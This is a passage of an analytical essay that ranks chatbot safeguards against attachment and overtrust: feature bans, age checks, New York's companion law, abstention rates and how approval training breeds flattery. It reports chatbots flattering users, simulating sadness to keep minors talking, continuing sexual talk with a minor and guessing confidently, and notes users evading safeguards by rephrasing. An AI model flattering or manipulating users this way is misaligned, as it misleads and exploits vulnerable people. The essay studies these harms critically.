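1. Does it act on the source, on exposure or on the person?
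2. Does it need a decision by the user each time?
3. Does ordinary code enforce it, or does it depend on a model behaving as trained?
4. Can the user or the company quietly undo it?

The answers about place and user decisions determine a safeguard's level. The answers about enforcement and undoing don't change the level, but they affect how much confidence to have in it.

A safeguard acts on the source if it changes what the chatbot produces, and it is then classed as elimination or substitution. It acts on exposure if it changes how much of the output reaches people, for how long, or which people. It acts on the person if it works through what users know or do.

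The question about user decisions comes from the hospital needles, where a safer device did much less good when the old one was left beside it. A safeguard that works only when the user reads, remembers or agrees to something cannot rank above an administrative control, whatever it acts on. A limit that is on by default protects people who never open the settings page, unlike one that users have to find and turn on.

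How a safeguard is enforced matters as well as its purpose. Suppose a company wants conversations to stop after an hour. It can build a timer that closes the session, or it can write the rule into the system prompt, the text placed before every conversation to instruct the model. The two measures would look the same in a press release, but only the timer closes the session whatever the user types. The written rule works only if the model keeps track of time and still follows the rule when a distressed user pleads for ten more minutes.

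NIOSH already asks whether users can interfere with a control. In a factory, it is hard to remove a machine's casing without anyone noticing, but a chatbot company can rewrite a system prompt or replace a model overnight, and users may only sense that something feels different. Users can also get round a safeguard by rephrasing a request, opening a second account or changing apps. For the experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) needed chatbots that stayed warm or cold to a set degree. They altered the model's internal activity directly because participants could have overridden a prompt more easily with their own instructions.

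### Applying the tests

| Safeguard | Acts on | User decision each time? | Depends on | Who can undo it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a companion feature | Source | No | Ordinary code | Company | Elimination |
| Pre-approved replies to high-risk questions | Source | No | Ordinary code, usually with a model to recognise the question | Company; user, by rephrasing | Substitution |
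| Retraining against flattery | Source | No | Trained behaviour | Company, with its next model | Substitution |
| System-prompt instruction not to claim feelings | Source | No | Trained behaviour | Company, by editing a line; user, by persistent prompting | Substitution, with low confidence |
| Classifier that reroutes risky chats to a more cautious model | Exposure | No | Two trained models | Company, by changing a threshold; user, by rephrasing | Engineering control |
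| Enforced session cap | Exposure | No | Ordinary code | Company; user, by switching apps | Engineering control |
| Age check against an identity document | Exposure | No | Mostly ordinary code | User, with a borrowed document | Engineering control |
| Age check by typing a birth date | Exposure | Yes | The user's honesty | User | Administrative control |
| Break reminder | Exposure | Yes | The user's response | User, by dismissing it | Administrative control |
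| "I am an AI" label | Person | Yes | The user's attention | User, by ignoring it | Administrative control |
| Literacy course | Person | Yes | The user's memory and effort | User, by forgetting | Administrative control |
| User's own custom instructions | Source, for that user only | To set up and maintain | Trained behaviour | User | PPE |
| Checking important answers elsewhere | Person | Yes | The user's effort and skill | User, by skipping it | PPE |

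Several of these placements are debatable. Retraining against flattery, which some people would call elimination, is closer to substitution because the chatbot still does its job and still flatters sometimes. It also calls for NIOSH's check on substitutes, since a model trained to agree less may start contradicting users who are right. The system-prompt instruction belongs at the same level because it also targets the chatbot's behavior. Administrative controls change what people do, so the instruction doesn't belong there, even though it is a rule that the model may or may not follow. In the columns on dependence and undoing, it does worse than any other safeguard above the middle of the table.

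Before large language models, most chatbots matched each question to a reply that a person had written. Stanley and Lettie recommend keeping such pre-approved replies for high-stakes questions and letting the model answer the rest. Their example is an eating disorder charity whose chatbot gave harmful diet advice. Pre-approved replies cannot contain improvised diet tips, but the system still has to recognise that a question is about dieting.

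The rerouting classifier fits better under engineering controls, alongside physical barriers, than under substitution. A rerouted user does get a safer model, but the riskier model stays in service, and the classifier protects users only if it catches the right conversations. A classifier can also look for attachment. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a separate checker for signs of a parasocial bond, a one-sided bond with a figure who cannot return it.

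NIOSH lists rest breaks and limits on access among administrative controls, but a session cap or age check enforced by software works more like an engineering control, such as a locked gate. In a factory, supervisors have to enforce the breaks and workers have to respect the signs that restrict access. When software ends the session or refuses the account, nobody has to remember the rule. A break reminder still relies on the user to stop, so it belongs on a different level from a session cap, although proposals on screen time often include both.

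A ban's level in the hierarchy also depends on its age check. Bernstein argues that proposed bans on companion chatbots for children amount to product recalls, which take an unsafe product off the market until the manufacturer has redesigned it. Such a ban is nominally elimination, but if adults can still use the product, a child's protection depends entirely on the age check. A ban enforced by asking for a birth date is therefore an administrative control.

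Training courses are an administrative control, although they are sometimes described as equipping users to protect themselves, which makes them sound like protective equipment. A course on checking AI output corresponds to a lesson on inserting an earplug. The closest match to the earplug is the checking itself, which the user has to do properly for every important answer. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure would be an inadequate check, like a badly fitted earplug.

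Custom instructions, the standing requests that some chatbots let users write, are a less exact match for personal equipment. A user has to write "don't flatter me" only once, and it then changes how the chatbot answers. But the instruction protects nobody else, it may be badly worded, and the user can delete it when they most want flattery. Personal equipment has the same weaknesses, so custom instructions belong at that level, even though the same words in a company's system prompt would count as substitution for every user.

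### Precedents for psychological hazards

Workplace regulators have adapted the hierarchy of controls to stress, bullying and overwork. This precedent is relevant to chatbots because critics could object that the hierarchy suits only physical hazards, since no physical barrier can contain loneliness or misplaced confidence.

NIOSH (2016) published a version of the hierarchy for its Total Worker Health programme, which covers workers' general well-being as well as injuries. Its five steps are eliminate, substitute, redesign, educate and encourage. CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, applies them to work stress in its web guidance, starting with policies that remove causes such as excessive demands and bullying, then training supervisors, offering resilience training to everyone and providing access to counselling. The lowest step, encourage, replaces protective equipment and includes email and text-message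 prompts to make healthier choices. A chatbot's break reminder is very close to such a prompt, so this version would rank it below a literacy course. CDC calls the scheme a conceptual model and orders the steps by expected effectiveness, so the ranking reflects specialists' judgement without testing it.

The Australian state of Victoria has put a similar order into law. Since 1 December 2025, employers there have had to eliminate risks from psychosocial hazards, such as high job demands or sexual harassment, where reasonably practicable. Otherwise, they must reduce the risk by changing the management or design of work, the equipment, the systems or the environment, or by using information, instruction or training. According to WorkSafe Victoria's *Psychological health regulations frequently asked questions*, an employer may rely on training alone only when none of the other changes is reasonably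 practicable. When an employer combines measures, training must not be the main one, though VGSO's *VPS employer guide*, from the state government's solicitors, notes that this limit also depends on what is reasonably practicable.

WorkSafe Victoria partly accepts the objection, saying that the traditional hierarchy is "not as well suited" to psychosocial hazards. The regulations keep the top of the hierarchy and still rank training low, but they merge most of the levels between and do not rank changes to management, equipment and work design against one another. This fits the injury research, which also provided little information about the middle levels. For chatbots, it suggests that arguing over whether a session cap outranks a rerouting classifier is less useful than noticing that a company offers only labels, reminders and courses. The Victorian rules bind employers, not chatbot developers,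 but they forbid the equivalent of a developer choosing a warning when it could retrain its model.

Administrative controls and PPE are likely to be less effective for people using chatbots at home than for workers, which also strengthens the case for the upper levels. ISO/IEC point out that employers can often control risks better than anyone can at home, because they can train workers and require them to use equipment and follow procedures. A person talking to a companion chatbot at home has no supervisor to do this.

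### When the hazard is also the benefit

A harder objection, which applies mainly to companionship, is that a feature that harms one user through emotional attachment may comfort another, or may have comforted the same user a month earlier. Preventing a wrong answer about a drug doesn't raise this problem, because nobody benefits from the wrong answer.

Plenty of research supports this objection. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists potential benefits that each correspond to one of the harms it describes. A companion that is always available may isolate one person but help another through a depressed night. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of 35 studies, found that the human-like features that gave children companionship and emotional safety also brought risks of dependency and of displacing other relationships. Bernstein, who wants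 strict regulation, cites a study of students using Replika in which 3% said the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. Elimination could have deprived those students of potentially lifesaving help.

If people use a companion chatbot for its warmth, a cold one is no substitute. The developer would then have to choose between removing the product and relying on the hierarchy's weaker levels.

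That conclusion follows only if a companion's warmth cannot be separated from its harmful behavior, and it probably can. The woman whose companion kept asking for reassurance could have had the same affection and attention without the demands. Another participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* was upset that her parents did not support her going to a concert, and her companion told her they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. It could have been just as sympathetic without setting her against her parents. Kirk and colleagues offer some experimental support for separating the two. People liked relationship-seeking chatbots more and became more attached to them, but did not find them more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no discernible psychosocial benefit. But the participants were a cross-section of British adults, and the people who value companions most may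 differ from them.

Labelling is another proposed way to keep the benefit without the harm. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) finds that the literature supports no general verdict for or against human-like design. Much depends on whether the company discloses what it has built and whether users knowingly take part in make-believe. But the people whose posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied often knew that the companion was artificial and still felt guilt, obligation or grief. Knowing that a relationship is make-believe may make it more honest, but may not make it easier to leave.

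The hierarchy can indicate how reliably a safeguard will reduce a hazard, but not whether the reduction is worth what users lose. ISO/IEC allow for that judgment by defining safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and by making what is tolerable depend partly on a product's suitability for its purpose. A developer of a companion chatbot might reasonably choose substitution over elimination, keeping most of the chatbot's warmth even though some attachment and dependence would remain.

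Changing the source can also cause harm. According to Harvard's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), attached users may feel distress and even grief when an update alters their companion's persona. ISO/IEC warn designers not to reduce one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one. A safer design doesn't cause new users this loss, because they never knew the old persona. Retraining a companion that people already love needs advance notice, perhaps a gradual change, and help for those who decide to leave.

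## Removing or replacing companion features

A company can remove a companion chatbot's hazards by closing the product, dropping one feature, retiring a version of the underlying model, or barring a group of users. How close each measure comes to elimination depends on what it leaves in place.

| Removal of | Example | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | The closure of Soulmate | Every conversation on the service | Users' attachment, and rival apps |
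| A feature | Replika's withdrawal of erotic role-play in 2023 | One kind of conversation | The companion, and the user's bond with it |
| A model version | OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | One model's way of replying | ChatGPT, running a different model |
| A group's access | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s | Chat for users the company identifies as minors | The same characters, for adults and for minors it fails to identify |

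Character.AI's ban therefore counts as elimination only for the minors the company identifies. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City and Los Angeles had announced bans on students' use of generative AI. School bans like these are also incomplete, because a district has little control over the apps students open at home.

### Character.AI's ban and bankruptcy

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first cap their chats at two hours a day, then lower the cap over the following weeks. *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that families had been filing a growing number of lawsuits over the previous year. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said ending open-ended chat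 for minors "wasn't a very hard decision".

The company therefore used the daily cap, an engineering control, as a step towards removal. It also offered teenagers a substitute. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that they could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. Adults kept open-ended chat, so the source of the hazard remained in use.

A year later, on 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned users that it would wind down the whole platform if it found no suitable buyer. In December it selected Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the service running, and existing users will keep their characters and chat histories. A court must still approve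 the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

Character.AI says it will not transfer any under-18 accounts or their data. Forty-two state attorneys general had tried to block the sale over children's privacy. They claimed that the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). But the company can hold back only the accounts it knows belong to minors, so the account of a 15-year-old who registered as 22 will presumably go to the new owner.

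A company's own ban could also easily lapse after a sale, whereas a legal prohibition would bind any owner. The buyer of Character.AI has promised to maintain the company's safety and privacy standards, but the announcement of the sale contains no specific commitment to keep minors out of open-ended chat.

### Laws that prohibit features

New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) prohibits certain chatbot behaviour towards anyone under 18, whereas many earlier chatbot laws required companies to disclose that the user was talking to a machine. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act lists twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features", which are grouped here by type.

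| Type | What a chatbot's operator may not provide to minors |
|---|---|
| Pretending to be a person | Output suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions; deception about its mechanical nature |
| Pretending to have a relationship | Output implying a personal or professional relationship or an authority role; personal opinions and emotional appeals; other simulated companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation |
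| Flattery and probing | Flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions |
| Memory | Use of health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session |
| Engagement | Output that puts keeping the user engaged above the chatbot's safety guardrails |
| Dangerous content | Promotion of suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouragement of secrecy or isolation; sexually explicit material |

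The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it could include a general assistant such as ChatGPT, not just products sold as companions. Although its title refers to companions, the law also addresses overtrust, since a child may be more inclined to believe a chatbot that flatters or poses as a professional.

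An operator can comply with some of these rules much more reliably than with others. Ordinary code can stop a chatbot from retrieving yesterday's conversation, but flattery comes from the trained model and is much harder to rule out. The law applies to features that produce the listed behaviour "at any point" during an interaction. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection non-profit, has pointed out that a single unexpected reply might therefore create liability. A cautious operator might decide that the only safe way to comply is to withdraw chat from minors altogether. California's new chatbot law, SB 1119, generally requires "reasonable measures" instead, along with risk assessments and independent audits.

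The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 covers both companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards. Chatbots inside social networks or games could not be switched on automatically, and minors would need an easy way to opt out.

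New York prohibits an operator's chatbot from implying any personal relationship with a child, while the European proposal prohibits only simulated relationships that are likely to cause dependence. The European rule therefore permits more harmless attachment. It is also harder to apply, because a provider has to predict the effects of months of use, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Under New York's rule, an inspector can often identify a violation from one reply. Roeingh notes that Article 14 does not expressly address model training, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend.

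The two texts also differ on memory. Both restrict it because a chatbot that remembers a child's fears can seem to know the child, but only the European proposal makes an exception where safety requires memory. New York's rule may prevent a chatbot from using a child's earlier mention of a peanut allergy to warn them when they ask about a peanut bar the next day. The same could apply if a child had disclosed suicidal thoughts the night before. New York could add a safety exception without weakening the rest of the law.

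### Age checks

Rules that apply only to minors require operators to know who is a minor. New York's law makes the restricted version the default, and an operator may provide the listed features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Until the state issues detailed rules, a user's own statement about age counts only if it says they are under 18, so typing a false birth date cannot unlock the adult version. Operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information used to check age immediately afterwards, with narrow exceptions.

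The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objects that this design is inconsistent. The council was commenting on an earlier version, but the final text keeps the feature it criticised. The law defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor, yet it requires an age check for everyone before the listed features become available. Adults must therefore prove their age or accept a chatbot designed for children.

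Character.AI's experience shows why legislators distrust self-declared ages. While the company was still working on its ban, guidance from Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that Character.AI asked only for a date of birth, which users could easily falsify. The company then introduced an age model that classifies users partly by the characters they talk to, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Even so, *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes enforcement as weak and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get in.

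A model that infers age will mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors. In a test on 1,000 posts, the language model that Namvarpour and colleagues used to identify teenagers' posts found 74% of those labelled as teenage and, judging from their accuracy figures, wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the rest. On a platform with 21 million accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, an equally accurate model would miss about 546,000 minors and bar about 300,000 adults. A platform's model may do better because it can analyse whole chat histories, but teenagers who know how it works can try to mislead it.

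Document and face checks may lead to fewer mistakes, but they deter some people. One user whose post Namvarpour and colleagues studied left a platform that asked for face verification because they feared hackers or exposure. Such users may stop using companion chatbots or look for one without these checks.

### Substitutes for open-ended chat

TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes the feature Character.AI offered teenagers as a substitute for chat. In Stories, users choose how the characters and plot develop, whereas an open-ended chatbot responds to whatever they confide and can send unprompted messages. Stories should therefore weaken the impression of a companion who listens and waits for the user to return.

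This argument is plausible, but it describes how the product works and does not measure its effects on users. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* called the format "less psychologically dubious" than role-play with a chatbot, but said it was not yet clear how teenagers would use it. A proper test would follow everyone who lost open-ended chat, including those who never opened Stories. Studying only the teenagers who stayed could make Stories look safer than it is, because those most attached to their companions may have gone elsewhere.

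Stories also replaces only part of what teenagers used the chatbots for. It may suit those who came for creative play, but not those who wanted comfort. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed posts in which users described working through painful experiences in fictional scenes, or using role-play to describe panic they could not explain directly. One user practised romantic conversations with a chatbot before confessing feelings to a crush. Choosing between plot options leaves little room for this kind of rehearsal, so for these users Stories is closer to removing the chatbots than replacing them.

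A narrow task tool is another possible substitute. New York's law exempts chatbots offered solely for customer service, and those offered solely for efficiency, research or technical help, if they cannot respond on other topics. A tool that can discuss only spreadsheets is poorly suited to confiding in, and an operator can tighten its limits by restricting topics in software. It can still give a wrong formula in a confident tone, so it reduces the risk of emotional dependence more than the risk of overtrust.

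A company may bring back a product it has replaced if users reject the substitute, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, presenting the change as a technical upgrade, not as protection against attachment. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. This left the old product available beside the new one, as the Texas hospital did with its needles, which let the users most attached to GPT-4o return to it.

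Users complained that the warmth of OpenAI's GPT-5 had become "muted", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). But later the same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's warmth had encouraged him. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI ended software developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026, after announcing the date earlier that year. Users again protested under the hashtag #keep4o.

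### Grief after a withdrawal

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical uses. Some posts did both. One user wrote of having "lost Solace today", apparently the name of a companion. Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Retiring a model to reduce attachment would therefore also disrupt people who depend on it for work.

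The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. Lai concludes that taking away users' choice helped turn individual grievances into a collective protest, because posts about lost choice were more likely to demand rights. That association does not establish what caused the protest, but it is a reason for companies to give notice of a withdrawal and explain it, which takes little effort.

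Earlier removals produced similar reactions. When Replika withdrew erotic role-play in 2023, some users experienced the change as their companion's death, according to research that Lai summarises. They felt grief and betrayal even though the companions still answered. A change in tone can be enough to cause such a reaction. One user in the posts studied by Namvarpour and colleagues wanted a familiar character back, with its usual wording, emojis and excited punctuation. Users can therefore lose a companion even if they keep their account and full chat history.

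Teenagers grieved over Character.AI's ban too, even though the company gave four weeks' notice and reduced their hours gradually. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes one who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." Olga Lopez, 13, said she was losing her memories with the bots, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Another teenager had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were unavailable. We can't tell whether the gradual reduction helped, because no comparable group lost access overnight.

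These accounts show that grief can be severe, but not how common it is or how long it lasts, because people who were barely upset or soon recovered had little reason to post. The grief also does not show that the withdrawal was a mistake. Distress at a chatbot's absence is one sign of dependence, which removal is meant to prevent, although people also grieve for things that were good for them.

Some users were relieved. One self-described teenager was angry about Character.AI's ban "but also so happy", because it might finally end an addiction. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed posts from two Reddit communities, one devoted to chatbot addiction, and found many accounts of people struggling to stop. They classified 176 posts as mainly about addiction, dependence or displaced relationships, and 153 as mainly about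 relapse, recovery and support. Such communities attract people who already see their use as a problem. Unlike a reminder, removal spares these people from having to decide every evening not to open the app.

### Moving to other apps

Removal protects users only if they do not replace the chatbot with something worse. Lai describes a study by the communication researcher Jaime Banks in which some users tried to recreate their companions on other services after Soulmate closed. Small developers have also recruited people leaving Character.AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four developers of companion or role-play apps for *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," said Dennis Colley, whose app HereHaven has a core audience aged roughly 16 to 25.

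Some of these apps are probably more hazardous than the product users left. Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed asked for no verifiable proof of age, and often users only had to tick a box. Seewa AI, a one-man service in Paris, told users their chats were encrypted, although its developer could read them all. It also emailed users who had been away for several days messages such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Another app, OpenCharacter, let users bring their own models, including ones without safety guardrails.

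The net effect of a ban on companion features depends on how many users move to another app and how hazardous that app is. If a share d of the barred users move to an app r times as hazardous as the old one, the remaining hazard is d × r of the original. If 20% move to an app three times as hazardous, 0.2 × 3, or 60%, of the original hazard remains, so the ban reduces it by 40%. If 40% move to the same app, the hazard rises to 120% of the original. This calculation leaves out users' grief at losing the companion and any benefits they lose.

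Neither number is known. The developers stood to gain from reporting strong demand, and their accounts do not show how many users came because of the ban. Luong, who built OpenCharacter, said it had 100,000 users, but some may never have used Character.AI, and others may have left it for different reasons. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users. Character.AI had millions, so the apps in the Bureau's report could have absorbed only a small part of its audience. Other users may have moved to larger uncensored services.

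Barred users may move to small services, which is a reason to apply the same rules to every provider. New York's law has no exemption for small companies, but it would be difficult to enforce against a single developer abroad. The European proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from the duty to monitor risks after release, and a service the size of Seewa AI would probably qualify for this exemption.

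### Bans, targeted limits and parental tools

Supporters of prohibition argue that children should not have to protect themselves from a product designed to keep them using it. Brinsa reports that the memo accompanying New York's bill describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, creating guilt that keeps them talking. Jim Steyer, head of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, called the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The posts collected by Namvarpour and colleagues give the supporters' argument some support. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another told a chatbot that they were underage, but it continued with sexual language, which suggests that a child's objection is a weak safeguard.

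Critics say broad rules also remove useful products. The Business Council argues that students from poorer households, who may use AI in place of a private tutor, would lose most if companies withdrew educational tools. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could restrict homework help and coding assistants and that its vague wording raises free-speech concerns. Both groups represent businesses that would bear the costs, but the concern about wording has support beyond the industry. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined. Brinsa reports her organisation's example of a chatbot that says it is proud of a child for confiding in it, which a court might see as harmless support or as illegal flattery.

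Some of the young people affected want something between a ban and free access. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, users supported sensible limits for younger people and a block on sexual material, but objected to also losing comfort and creative play. One had used an app to manage their mental health until an age restriction shut them out. Prohibiting particular chatbot behaviours would fit these users' preferences better than Character.AI's removal of all open-ended chat. New York's law falls between these two approaches because it targets behaviour but defines some of it so broadly that companies may withdraw the whole product.

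Parental tools would leave more of these decisions to families. OpenAI announced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI gives parents reports on their child's activity and time on the service. Such tools are administrative controls, because they do nothing until a parent sets them up or acts on what they show. Parents also have to know which apps to look for. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts about young people's AI use in Reddit communities for parents and for teenagers. Parents and teenagers mentioned general assistants at similar rates (22% and 20%), but parents mentioned companion platforms only about half as often as teenagers did. The parents and teenagers were not from the same families, and only about 60 of the parents' posts named any platform. If the gap is real, parents are most likely to overlook the apps on which children form the strongest attachments.

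## Design changes that reduce overtrust

Elimination is rarely an option for overtrust because a chatbot that gives no answers is useless, whereas a company can withdraw a companion feature and still have a product to sell. The strongest measures available for overtrust therefore replace a chatbot's answers with less hazardous ones. A developer can train a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, and to stop confirming users' mistaken claims. The developer can also add steps that prompt people to think before they accept an answer, although these help only if people respond to the prompt.

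### Declining to answer

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. If it is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. Such a model can avoid many mistakes by abstaining, or declining to answer, when its confidence is too low.

How low is too low depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a probability p of being right is then worth p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is more than nothing only if

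p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers lose no points, k is 0 and any guess is worth making. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, argues that the major tests encourage developers to build models that attempt every question, because these tests score a wrong answer no lower than an abstention. The firm created its own test of difficult factual questions in subjects such as health, law and software. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model guessed when it could not answer correctly.

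Leading models differed widely on this measure in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The hallucination rate leaves out right answers, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all a model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Combining the index with the hallucination rate gives a rough estimate of what three of the models did with every 100 questions.

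| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

The last column matters most to a person deciding whether to believe an answer. Opus answered about 17 more questions correctly than Argon, but it gave about eight times as many wrong answers. Everyday questions are easier than these, so all three models should do better in ordinary use.

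Changes between versions suggest that guessing is largely a design choice, not a fixed consequence of how much a model knows. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Artificial Analysis measured nearly the same accuracy for both, 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and one fewer right answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% for an earlier model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly.

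A company can also reverse a reduction in guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and Carbon guesses more often than Argon. This did little harm to either model's place in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, where Carbon came first and GPT-6.2 Astra came second. That ranking gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of guessing a weight of 5%.

### The cost of abstention

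Argon left half of the questions unanswered, and some of the people asking would have been better off with a guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of the test, Argon answered 50% of questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra answered 63%. They scored almost the same on the index, at 42 and 43, because Astra's extra right answers made up for its extra wrong ones.

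That equality depends on a wrong answer losing as many points as a right answer earns. This may be reasonable for a quiz but not for a question about a drug dose. If each wrong answer lost five points instead of one, Argon would score about 12 and Astra about −31. With no penalty for wrong answers, Astra would win by 13 points. A developer that wants to limit overtrust without making its chatbot tiresome could therefore require the chatbot to be more confident before answering medical or legal questions than before answering questions about films.

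A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful, since one that declined every question would score 0%. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in September 2026 was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Users who get no answer can also take the question to another chatbot that guesses, just as people leave one companion app for another.

The rate also depends on the test. Argon guessed on 15% of the questions it could not answer correctly in the earlier version of the test and on 4% in the later one, while GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed. Developers' own figures can differ even more from outside ones. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% on launch day. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance.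 Neither figure is comparable with the 51% from Artificial Analysis, which is a share of only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Still, a buyer who saw only the 2% would get a very different impression of how far to trust the model.

Looking up the answer is often better than declining. Artificial Analysis tests what models have learned in training, whereas many chatbots can search the web or a company's documents. But a model has to search for the right thing, and Stanley and Lettie point out that a chatbot becomes less likely to find everything relevant as a collection of documents grows. It may also misstate what it finds.

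New York City's MyCity chatbot contradicted the city's own policies on basic topics, in ways that could have led people to break the law, according to Stanley and Lettie. The city left the wrong answers in place, added a disclaimer and described the launch as a period of testing. These were administrative controls, but the hazard was in the chatbot's answers. When Air Canada argued that the correct refund policy had been elsewhere on its website, the tribunal replied that a customer could not be expected to know which parts of the site were more accurate.

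### How training on approval produces flattery

Abstention reduces wrong answers that come from ignorance. Sycophancy is a different problem, because a model may agree with a user's mistake even when it would have answered correctly if the user had given no opinion.

Training on human approval usually begins with people comparing two replies to the same message and choosing the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each reply, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Suppose two replies are equally accurate but one flatters the user, and people choose the flattering one 55% of the time. In the standard method, the flattering reply's score is higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

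The next stage of training can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. Developers normally penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty and Δ is the difference in score, training that worked perfectly would multiply the odds of the flattering reply by

e^(Δ/β)

If the chatbot was at first equally likely to give either reply, and β is 0.05, the odds become about 55 to 1. Real training does not reach this ideal, and the value of β is only an example. But the calculation shows how a slight preference for flattery among the people who trained a chatbot could lead it to flatter people almost every time.

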